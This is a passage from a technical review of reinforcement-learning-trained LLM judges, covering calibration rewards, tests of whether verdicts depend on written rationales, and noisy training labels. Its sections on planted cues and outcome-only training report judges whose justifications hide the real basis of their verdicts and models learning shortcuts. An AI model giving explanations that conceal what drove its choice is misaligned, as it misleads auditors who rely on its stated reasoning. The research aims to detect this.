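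Their judge states how strongly it prefers one answer, rather than giving a probability. It earns 4 points for the right ranking and loses points based on how far its ratings are from the recorded ones. Suppose, on a scale from −3 to +3, the recorded rating is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Ignoring the smaller terms, a judge that guesses +1 averages −0.3 points and one that guesses +3 averages −1.3. Unlike in JudgeLRM, a judge loses points for overstating a preference that is wrong.

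### Experiments with calibrated rewards

Damani and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
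|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had always claimed certainty. Its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model, because it had to state its confidence only at test time. A separate classifier trained to predict when the model was right reduced calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA, but only to 0.24 on the other datasets.

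On HotpotQA, the combined reward left accuracy about the same but made the model far better at reporting when it was guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. These were open-ended questions, so the results may not carry over to pairwise judges.

Raj and colleagues' judge is closer to the pairwise case. As training went on, its calibration kept improving but its accuracy did not. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. However, they report no version trained without the calibration terms, so these terms may not be the cause of the higher score.

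Developers can also calibrate a judge after training. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of FuturixAI, use a judge that writes no rationale and outputs the probability that a solution is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options and adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. On solutions that another model wrote during its own training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary language model of the same origin adjusted in the same way. On problems that the model that wrote the solutions mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28%, but only 17% of the solutions were correct.

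## Whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning

Spurious correctness and rationale consistency compare a judge's reasons with somebody else's. They can't show whether the judge used its reasons to reach the verdict. Suppose that, on the prism pair, a judge writes that 96 divided by 16 is 6, so the first answer is right and the second contains a slip, and then names the first answer. Its rationale could have any of three properties:

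- The rationale agrees with a reference if a teacher who marked the pair gave the same reason.
- The verdict follows from the rationale if a reader who saw only the rationale would choose the first answer too.
- The rationale causes the verdict if the judge would have been less likely to name the first answer after writing something else.

A judge's verdict might not depend on its written rationale, even if the rationale matches the teacher's and supports the verdict. For example, the judge might choose the first answer because it is longer and then write out the correct division. A rationale can also match a reference without supporting the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the rationales, they found that the judge's verdicts contradicted its rationales. And a verdict can depend on a rationale that doesn't support it, for example if the judge always chooses whichever answer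 it mentioned last.

### Cutting the rationale short

One way to test whether the rationale affects the verdict is to stop the judge partway through writing and force it to choose. On the prism pair, one judge might give the first answer a probability of 50% before writing anything, 55% after a paragraph about clarity, and 98% after working out the division. Another might give it 98% from the start. The first judge's verdict depended on working out the division, while the second would have chosen the same answer without a rationale.

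Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this test into a measure called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ of the $T$ tokens of its reasoning. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with hardly any of its reasoning.

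Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the answer follows from the written reasoning. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, reads the reasoning with the final answer deleted and predicts that answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

### Reasoning trained on outcomes alone

Yu and colleagues studied general reasoning models, not judges. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters) and a 3B Llama model, using a reward that depended only on the final answer. The tasks were 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, such as small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. They chose tasks that the 3B Qwen model could already solve some of the time, and their main results are for that model.

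Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations, and its answer depended on them. In matrix manipulation, its accuracy could rise while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

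A second experiment supports these results without relying on truncated text, which does not occur in training. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the model that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one measure ended higher, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore seems to have helped on some tasks but not on others, even though the reward was the same.

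They tried two remedies. The first was to have the model imitate worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, the final values depended on the number of examples:

| Worked examples | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
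| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. These contained the reasoning but no separate final answer, so that the model would learn a method rather than the solutions.

The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, with a weight of 1, and needs no expert text. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding either measure raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning to raise SR, they also deleted paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

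A model could exploit the CIR reward by delaying the decisive step, because CIR is highest when the final answer stays improbable until the last few tokens. A judge trained with this reward might learn to open with several noncommittal paragraphs.

### From puzzles to judges

The label reward has the same structure as the reward in these experiments, so the same thing could happen to judges. The size of the judges' gains also suggests this, because CIR and SR rose reliably only with very large gains in accuracy, and Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise J1 judges gained less than 10 points on PPE Correctness. Unlike RM-R1, J1 was not first trained to imitate worked judgments. If the first remedy also works for judges, RM-R1's verdicts should depend more on its rationales than J1's do, although the two differ in many other ways.

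CIR values from the puzzles can't be compared directly with a judge's, because a judge chooses between two answers. Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two possible answers. On an open puzzle, the probability of the final answer can rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1, a divergence of 0.69 with natural logarithms. A judge that can't yet tell which answer is better starts at 0.5, and moving from there to certainty gives a divergence of only 0.22. Suppose a judge stays at 0.5 for the first 60% of its rationale and is certain afterwards. Its CIR is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13, which would count as low on the puzzles even though the rationale determined the verdict.

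SR works even less well for judges. If the rationale is empty and the separate model can't see the pair, it has to guess between A and B, so its two predictions agree about half the time by chance. A rationale that only praises A reveals the verdict even with the final letter deleted. One-sided praise, which label-only training made more common in one experiment, would therefore score well on SR without containing any evidence.

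A high CIR can be misleading too. Rationales often end with a sentence such as "so A is better", and the judge may copy its verdict from that sentence. To test whether the verdict depends on the reasons, an experimenter would have to remove every sentence that states the choice before forcing a verdict.

### Substituting a different rationale

Another test replaces the judge's rationale with one that favours the other answer. For the prism pair, an experimenter could insert a passage stating that 96 divided by 16 is 5 and then ask for the verdict. If the judge switches to the second answer, its verdict depends on the written rationale. If it still picks the first, its verdict may have been fixed before the rationale was written, or the judge may have detected the false arithmetic, as a good judge should.

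A rationale from the same judge makes for a fairer test. When a judge produces several outputs for one pair, some may end in A and others in B. The experimenter can delete the verdicts and any sentence that announces them, and then measure the probability of A after each rationale. If $v(c)$ is that probability after rationale $c$, the effect of the text is

$$v(c_A) - v(c_B),$$

where $c_A$ originally led to A and $c_B$ to B. A difference near 1 means that the remaining text decides the verdict, and a difference near 0 means that it has little influence.

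When a judge's outputs disagree on a pair, the difference must come from the words it sampled, because the prompt is the same each time. Unless the two verdict letters were still about equally likely after the reasoning, the earlier words must have decided between them. This doesn't mean the judge weighed the answers, since a randomly sampled opening such as "Answer A is stronger" could settle the verdict and the rest could follow from it. The role of the reasoning is even less clear on pairs where every output agrees, because the prompt alone may have determined the verdict. Such pairs were the majority when Raj and colleagues trained their judge.

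Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, tested a judge that produces a short series of intermediate steps before giving its verdict, instead of writing a rationale. Each step is a weighted mixture of word representations. For 398 pairs from RewardBench, they changed one criterion in the judge's instructions to favour a particular answer and recorded the steps the judge then produced. They inserted those steps after the original instructions. The judge's preference shifted with the inserted steps, so the steps carried at least part of the information behind the verdict. However, the judge had learned by imitation, and the result may not hold for written rationales or for reinforcement learning.

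### Planting an irrelevant cue

A rationale can also leave out something that influenced the verdict. To test for this, an experimenter attaches an irrelevant claim to each answer, for example that an expert wrote one of them, and then swaps the claims without changing the answers. If the verdict changes but the rationale never mentions the claims, the rationale does not fully explain the verdict.

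In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. When they labelled the first explanation as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When they swapped the dates, it chose the first 42% of the time, so at least 30% of its verdicts must have changed. When they labelled the first explanation "expert" and the second "unknown source", it chose the first 62% of the time, and swapping those labels lowered this to 44%. Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices by 16 percentage points on explanations but by only 4 on stories. No label appeared as a reason in any of the models' justifications, about 3,400 in total, which instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

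Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and added cues about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The dates again had large effects:

| Judge | Shift towards "new" stories | Justifications mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% |
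| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's justifications and 57% of Qwen's, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. A judge's justifications can therefore reveal a bias that remains uncorrected in its verdicts.

In both studies, the output format puts the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't have caused the choice. The results are good evidence that a justification written afterwards can hide a bias, but weaker evidence about judges that write their assessment first, as those trained with the label reward do. Writing first may not solve the problem either. The date might lead the judge to describe the newer answer more generously, and that description might then produce the verdict. The rationale would pass the truncation and substitution tests without revealing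 that the date had slanted it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closer to testing this order. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries that were labelled, correctly or incorrectly, with the kind of system that wrote them. In most experiments, the two summaries had the same content in different words. In one procedure, called proof-before-preference, the judge first writes notes with quotations and then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't change.

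When Tapwal and colleagues first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges using proof-before-preference. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of direct verdicts towards that summary, but at most 2 points with proof-before-preference. Some of this stability comes from ties, which were far more common with proof-before-preference and were usually the right verdict for summaries with equal content. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Their printed prompt also keeps the labels visible while the judge writes its notes, so it would be safer to hide the labels at that stage or have a second model decide from the notes alone.

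### Reading the verdict from activations

In the last test, an experimenter records the judge's activations, the numbers its layers compute, at the end of the prompt, before the judge writes anything. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the eventual verdict from these activations. If the probe predicts that the judge will choose the first prism answer before the judge has divided anything, the verdict may already be settled. But the probe might only have detected that the pair is easy, in which case real reasoning would reach the same verdict. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter would need to alter the activations and check whether the verdict changes while the rationale stays the same.

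Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish between information that a probe can read, information that can change the verdict when altered, and information that the judge uses. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average. A probe trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The judges evidently held information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, so finding information in the activations doesn't show that the judge used it.

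In a related experiment on 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram altered activations at different layers. The changes typically began to affect the verdict at layers 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. Failing to find a verdict with a simple readout therefore doesn't prove that the judge is undecided. Disabling a few components also reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen ones. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram read the verdict directly from the pair of answers, without a rationale in between.

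Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, let four judges reason briefly and recorded their activations just before the verdict. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, a probe used these activations to predict whether swapping the answers would change the judge's choice. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a pair whose verdict changes above one whose verdict doesn't, was between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. They point out that this doesn't establish what the judge used to reach its verdict. Because they recorded the activations after the reasoning, the result also doesn't show whether the judge had decided before it reasoned.

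### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

Several comparisons suggest that written reasoning helps a judge, whether or not it explains the verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. The thinking judges were more accurate on RewardBench and, on average, about 6% more consistent under biases such as answer order and irrelevant claims about identity. Giving the non-thinking judges examples, rubrics or several attempts generally didn't close the gap. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reasoning and non-reasoning judges were trained on labels from the same stronger judge, and the reasoning judges were more useful.

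The benefit of thinking depends on the task and the model. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, reports clear gains from thinking for 8B models, especially on questions with checkable answers. Larger models gained little, and thinking sometimes seemed to amplify their biases. This fits the puzzle results, since a judge that has to solve a problem benefits more from intermediate steps than one that already recognizes the better answer.

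A judge's intermediate steps don't have to be readable. Yuan and colleagues trained their wordless judge and a judge that writes its assessments on the same 35,612 examples and the same base models. With five votes per pair, the wordless judge averaged 67.8% over eight benchmarks at 4B and 69.0% at 8B, compared with 67.0% and 68.1% for the writing judge, and it used about a ninth as many steps. It learned those steps by compressing written assessments, so the text mattered during training, but the trained judge did just as well without it. Much of what a rationale contributes may therefore be computation that doesn't have to take the form of an explanation.

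### The missing experiment

No published causal test appears to have examined whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning in a judge trained by reinforcement learning on labelled pairs. A direct test would involve training two judges from the same base model, on the same pairs and with the same label reward. One would write a rationale before its verdict, and the other would give its verdict immediately. A third judge could be rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdict.

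*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers pushes a model towards the style of its thinking mode. A judge meant to give an immediate verdict could therefore start reasoning again during training if it can write anything before the verdict. Yu and colleagues avoided this by opening the answer field straight after the question, and the same method would work for a judge.

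The experimenters would then apply all four tests to the judges that write rationales, and to their base model, on new pairs. They would report mathematics and ordinary chat separately and repeat each training run several times to allow for chance differences between runs. Suppose the judge without a rationale did as well on chat pairs as the judge with one, and cutting or replacing the second judge's rationale hardly changed its verdicts. Its chat rationales would then contribute little to those verdicts, and comparison with the base model would show whether the label reward had caused this.

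### Uses that need more than accuracy

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the rationale caused the verdict. Someone who uses a judge to rank models or filter a dataset needs accurate verdicts and can check them against labelled pairs. A student who uses the rationale to correct a prism calculation needs the criticism to be true, and "96 divided by 16 is 6" is true regardless of how the judge reached its verdict.

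A person who audits a verdict by reading the rationale needs the rationale to reflect how the judge chose. An auditor checking whether a judge favours answers labelled as recent would find nothing suspicious in GPT-4o's justifications, although swapping the dates moved its choices by 30 points. The same problem arises when someone reads a judge's rationales to predict how it will do on unfamiliar pairs. If the judge really chooses by length, a reader can't tell from its sound remarks about arithmetic that it will fail when the longer answer is wrong. In both cases, changing the suspected cue and running the judge again is safer than relying on its rationale.

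## How far the known labels can be trusted

The label reward trains a judge to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose the label on the prism pair wrongly favoured the solution that gets 5. If six of eight outputs chose the correct solution, those six would each get an advantage of −0.58, and the other two would each get +1.73. Training would discourage the outputs that did the division properly. How often labels are wrong, and whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a judge can learn, depend on where the labels come from.

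### Checked final answers

For questions with a known answer, developers sample many solutions and pair one that reaches that answer with one that doesn't. For J4R, Xu and colleagues sampled solutions to MATH and ReClor problems from three models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Labels of this kind are probably the most reliable in use, but they record only whether the final answer is correct. Correct answers from bad reasoning are rare in competition mathematics, but ReClor's questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If a lucky guess is paired with a careful solution that has a slip at the end, the guess is labelled as better, and a judge that picks the solution with better reasoning loses reward.

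The program that checks the results also makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of the right ones. These errors matter because the rejected solutions supply the worse answer in every pair. If a model solves 80% of the problems and the checker rejects a tenth of its correct solutions, the rejected solutions include 8 correct ones for every 20 wrong ones, so 29% of them are correct. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

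In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the answers an earlier study had collected as wrong were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to match equal expressions. J1's maths pairs and J4R's pairs both rely on this kind of check, so some of them may contain two correct solutions. If those solutions differ only in notation, the judge is rewarded for preferring the notation that the checker accepts.

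Tests of computer programs tend to err by passing faulty code. When researchers gave the coding benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 29%. If a pair is built with weak tests, the answer labelled better may therefore be a program that doesn't work.

When labels come from checking answers, a judge can also learn to favor the model that is right more often instead of checking the solutions. Suppose a larger model solves 80% of the problems and a smaller one solves 50%. If a pair has one solution from each model and exactly one is right, the right one comes from the larger model 80% of the time. A judge that recognizes the larger model's style could then reach 80% accuracy on these pairs without checking either solution. Drawing both solutions from the same model removes this cue.

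### Deliberately worsened answers

For J1's WildChat pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model answer a distorted version of the user's request. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian dinner for four and the distorted request is for a vegetarian lunch for two. The answer to the distorted request may be just as well written, but it fits the original request less well. The label records only which request the model received.

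If the request is altered only slightly, the answer to the altered version may serve the user equally well, which makes the label close to arbitrary. If the request is altered a lot, that answer is off-topic, and a judge can find the better answer by matching words with the request. These pairs give a judge practice at checking that an answer addresses the request, which is part of judging, but little practice at comparing two relevant answers that differ in accuracy, depth or tact.

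J1's results fit this limit. Its 70B version scored 66.3% on PPE's human-preference pairs, against 65.9% before training, a difference within sampling error. On the pairs with checkable answers, it gained 7.2 points. The 8B version, however, gained 3.9 points on human preferences. Because the training mixed both kinds of pair, we can't tell from these results what either kind contributed.

### Human preferences

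HelpSteer3's labels come from hired annotators, and Chatbot Arena's come from visitors who compare two anonymous answers and vote. Each label records what one person or a few people preferred.

Very different models match these labels about equally often. Whitehouse and colleagues report scores from 55.5% to 68.3% on PPE's human-preference pairs, with most of the stronger models between 65% and 68%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is only 2.1 points ahead of an untrained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these pairs (68.0% against 65.9%), but it leads by 10.8 points on the pairs with checkable answers.

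Disagreement among the voters could explain the scores of 68%. If 70% of people preferred one answer in every pair, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single voter's label only 70% of the time, and two voters would agree on just 58% of the pairs. Scores of 68% might therefore be close to the highest achievable. Alternatively, the models may share a weakness that keeps all of them below that limit. Several independent votes on each pair would show which explanation is right, because they would measure how well people predict one another's choices.

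If voters disagree for reasons specific to each person, the errors in the labels are close to random, and the majority's view prevails over many pairs. But if most voters like long answers with headings, the labels consistently favour such answers, and the judge learns to favour them too. That may suit a developer who wants to predict votes, but it is a bias if the developer wants to know which answer is correct.

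### Labels from a stronger model

A strong model can label pairs cheaply, and GPT-4 produced the training scores for JudgeLRM. A judge trained on such labels learns the labeller's biases along with its good judgments. GPT-4o, for example, is more likely to choose a story when it is marked as new. If GPT-4o labelled pairs that included dates, a judge that ignored the dates would lose reward on every pair where the dates had changed GPT-4o's choice.

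Asking several models to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Three labellers that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority on about 90% of the pairs if their errors are independent, but on only 80% if they all fail on the same pairs. Current models' errors overlap a good deal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

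Models also make different errors from rule-based checkers. On MATH-500, one model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Replacing the rules with this model would therefore add errors to both halves of the pairs, especially the better half.

### Expert actions on web pages

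Some judges compare actions instead of answers. They help agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step, for example by clicking and typing on web pages. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge on about 30,000 pairs from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on everyday websites. The better action in each pair comes from an expert's demonstration, and the worse one from a rejected attempt.

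The judge reads the task, a text description of the page, the earlier steps and the two proposed actions, each with the agent's stated reason. It summarizes the state of the page, writes weighted criteria, compares the actions and picks one. Zhang and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate justifications that OpenAI's o3 wrote for 10,000 of the pairs. They then trained it on the rest with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when the verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

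The benchmark has 1,150 steps from four environments, and each step has one good action and four bad ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of single comparisons the judge gets right. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge prefers the good action in all four comparisons. Random guessing would score 6% on this measure. The table gives both, pairwise first, for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It leaves out the fourth environment, which has only 30 steps.

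| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 / 39.2 | 74.9 / 42.8 | 77.6 / 35.9 |
| Imitating the labels, with no reasoning | 85.1 / 60.9 | 80.9 / 52.7 | 79.6 / 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 96.2 / 86.0 | 71.1 / 35.8 | 74.9 / 37.9 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitating reasoning without criteria | 98.5 / 94.3 | 74.6 / 41.5 | 79.1 / 44.6 |
| WebArbiter (imitation with criteria, then reinforcement learning) | 97.1 / 89.5 | 88.4 / 68.7 | 82.1 / 70.2 |

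Reinforcement learning alone raised pairwise accuracy by 18 points on Mind2Web, the training environment, and lowered it slightly in the other two. The small drops could be chance, but the gain did not transfer. The judge learned something specific to Mind2Web or to the way its pairs were made. A judge trained simply to output the labels improved in all three environments, so the labels did contain something more general. The judge that scored highest on Mind2Web was mediocre in the other two environments, so a developer who tested only on Mind2Web would have chosen the wrong judge.

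One possible explanation is the way the training pairs were made. Expert actions and rejected actions come from different sources, so any difference in how their reasons are worded could reveal the label. Zhang and colleagues report no test for this. They publish counts of the action types in their benchmark and conclude that type gives no reliable signal, but the counts suggest a weak one. Typing text makes up 20.3% of the good actions and 8.3% of the bad ones, while scrolling and the rarest types are more common among the bad. If the types were independent within a step, a rule that ranked actions by type alone would be right on about 59% of the pairs.

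Expert labels can also mark an action as worse when it is just as good as the one the expert took, since many websites offer several routes to the same page. For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used rules to remove alternative actions that might still work, then reviewed the rest by hand and discarded any doubtful ones. They describe no such filter for the training pairs, which come from an existing collection. The filter makes the benchmark's labels more trustworthy, but it leaves only clearly bad alternatives, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can recognize the better of two reasonable actions.

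Success on whole tasks is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on matching an expert. When WebArbiter chose among five actions proposed by GPT-4o-mini at each step, the agent completed 40.5% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 23.5% without a judge. With GPT-4o the figures were 47.0% and 31.9%. (Zhang and colleagues took the figures without a judge from an earlier paper, so the conditions may differ slightly.)

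Neither an expert's choice of action nor the text description of a page records what each action would do, and the judge's mistakes show this gap. In one task on GitLab, a site for managing code, a user wanted to see a to-do list. One proposed action was to click the link, and the other was only to hover over it. The judge preferred hovering because it seemed safer, although hovering did nothing on that page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives a judge the missing information as a prediction of the page that each action would lead to. The results suggest that such predictions help even a judge trained only on labels, without written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

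### Steps labelled by their chance of success

For a task with a known answer, an agent's whole run can receive a label from its outcome. But a successful run may contain useless steps, and a failed one may contain good steps before a late mistake. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, therefore labelled single steps. Their agent, Qwen3-32B, answers hard questions by searching the web. To value a step, they let the agent continue from it $M$ times and count how often it reaches the known answer. If $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the success rates before and after step $t$, the step's score is

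$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1}) \times M/2.$$

Suppose $M = 8$ and the agent succeeds in 4 of 8 continuations before the step. If it succeeds in 6 of 8 after one search and 3 of 8 after another, the first search scores (0.75 − 0.5) × 4 = +1 and the second scores −0.5. The first search becomes the better member of a pair.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If two steps both lead to success half the time, they will still get different scores in 80% of cases, so the pair will get a meaningless label. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the label favours the worse step about 26% of the time. The score also depends on the agent, so a search that would help a more capable model may look useless.

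The judge, built on a 4B Qwen model, reads one step at a time, writes an analysis and predicts the score $\hat{g}$. GRPO trains it with two rewards:

$$r = \Big(1 - \frac{|g - \hat{g}|}{M}\Big) + w\, r_c, \qquad w = \frac{g^+ - g^-}{M}.$$

The first term rewards a prediction close to the estimated score. The second, $r_c$, rewards putting the two steps of a pair in the right order. Its weight $w$ grows with the gap between the better step's score $g^+$ and the worse step's score $g^-$, so pairs with a small gap, whose labels are the least certain, get less weight. In the example above, $w$ is 1.5/8, or 0.19.

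With the plain label reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel this weighting. It works here because the first term isn't multiplied by $w$.

Lee and colleagues tested the judge by letting it choose among four candidate steps. Across three sets of search questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 29.5% to 38.8%. Another judge, trained on the same data to call each step good or bad, raised it only to 31.0%. On the subsets used to compare rewards, the agent averaged 44.2% with the score reward alone, 43.1% with the comparison reward alone, 46.2% with both and 47.2% with the weighting. The evidence for the weighting is weak, because it added only 1.0 point on average and accuracy fell on one of the two sets of questions.

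Accuracy improved with up to eight candidates but fell at sixteen. Lee and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more steps that look informative, and the judge picks these over steps that submit the correct answer. The agent then keeps searching until it reaches its step limit. The label may contribute, because once the agent has found the answer, its estimated chance of success is already high, so submitting adds little to the score.

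### Testing pairs for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts before training a judge. One test is to train a simple classifier to pick the better answer without seeing the question, then measure its accuracy on new pairs. Another is to give the classifier only surface features, such as length, number of headings and presence of lists. If the labels are balanced, accuracy of 50% means that the information hidden from the classifier was necessary, and higher accuracy means that the label can be partly predicted without it.

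The stray marker in about 30% of the Skywork pairs shows how the second test works. A program that looked for the marker and guessed on the remaining pairs would have been right on 0.30 + 0.70 / 2 = 65% of all pairs, which would have alerted anyone who ran the test.

A high score with the question hidden can reflect faults visible in the answer itself, such as "96 divided by 16 is 5", rather than a shortcut. A shortcut can also exist when the score is low. For example, J1's distorted requests could produce two equally fluent answers that are indistinguishable with the question hidden, even though matching topic words against the question would identify the better one. Such pairs need a test in which the classifier sees only how many words each answer shares with the question.

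After training, the developer can check whether the judge uses a cue such as length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of the pairs and the judge is right on 80% overall. If it is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is better, it is right on only about 61% of the others. This gap suggests that length affects its verdicts, although the two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty.

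No one appears to have published such a test for the training pairs of any of the main reasoning judges. The closest substitutes concern test data. Xu and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers in ReasoningJudgeBench, and Zhang and colleagues counted action types. Both tests take little compute because neither requires training a judge.

### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. On a pair where a share $q$ of the verdicts is truly correct, a correct label pushes the judge towards the better answer with an average strength of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and a wrong label pushes it away equally strongly. The net push is

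$$(1 - 2e)\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, the judge still gets 80% of the training signal that fully correct labels would give. With 30% wrong it gets 40%, and with half wrong it gets none. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same boundary for checkers in general by comparing the rates at which a checker accepts right and wrong answers. If the rate is higher for right answers, errors mainly slow learning. If the rates are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the rate is higher for wrong answers, they come to dominate the model's output. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced this boundary.

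When a question has many possible answers, a wrong label often has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If the key to a maths problem mistakenly lists 731 and no output gives that answer, every output earns 0 and the weights don't change. A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so it will often produce the wrong one unless it is already confident in the right one. If a judge is right 95% of the time on a pair, all the verdicts will be correct in 66% of groups of eight, and a wrong label will have no effect in those groups.

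Random errors in the rewards have hurt some models trained to solve problems much more than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Another study of such models found that reversing the rewards of whole groups did less damage than reversing those of single outputs. A wrong label on a pair reverses the rewards of the whole group, so judges face the less damaging kind of error.

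Zhu and Kang object that real labelling errors aren't random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose labels were wrong answers that the same model had given earlier, after removing the 16% that were actually right. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than after training on correct labels. Five methods meant to cope with errors or stabilize training did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors, in a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 372. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate after training on the uncorrected version than on the corrected one.

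These results are more consistent than they seem. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors cancel over many examples, but a model can learn to reproduce errors that follow a rule. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong labels were the model's own earlier answers, so it was often rewarded for repeating those mistakes in training. For judges, personal disagreement among voters resembles harmless random error, while a shared preference for longer answers, a checker's preference for one notation and a stronger model's bias resemble the harmful errors that a model can learn.

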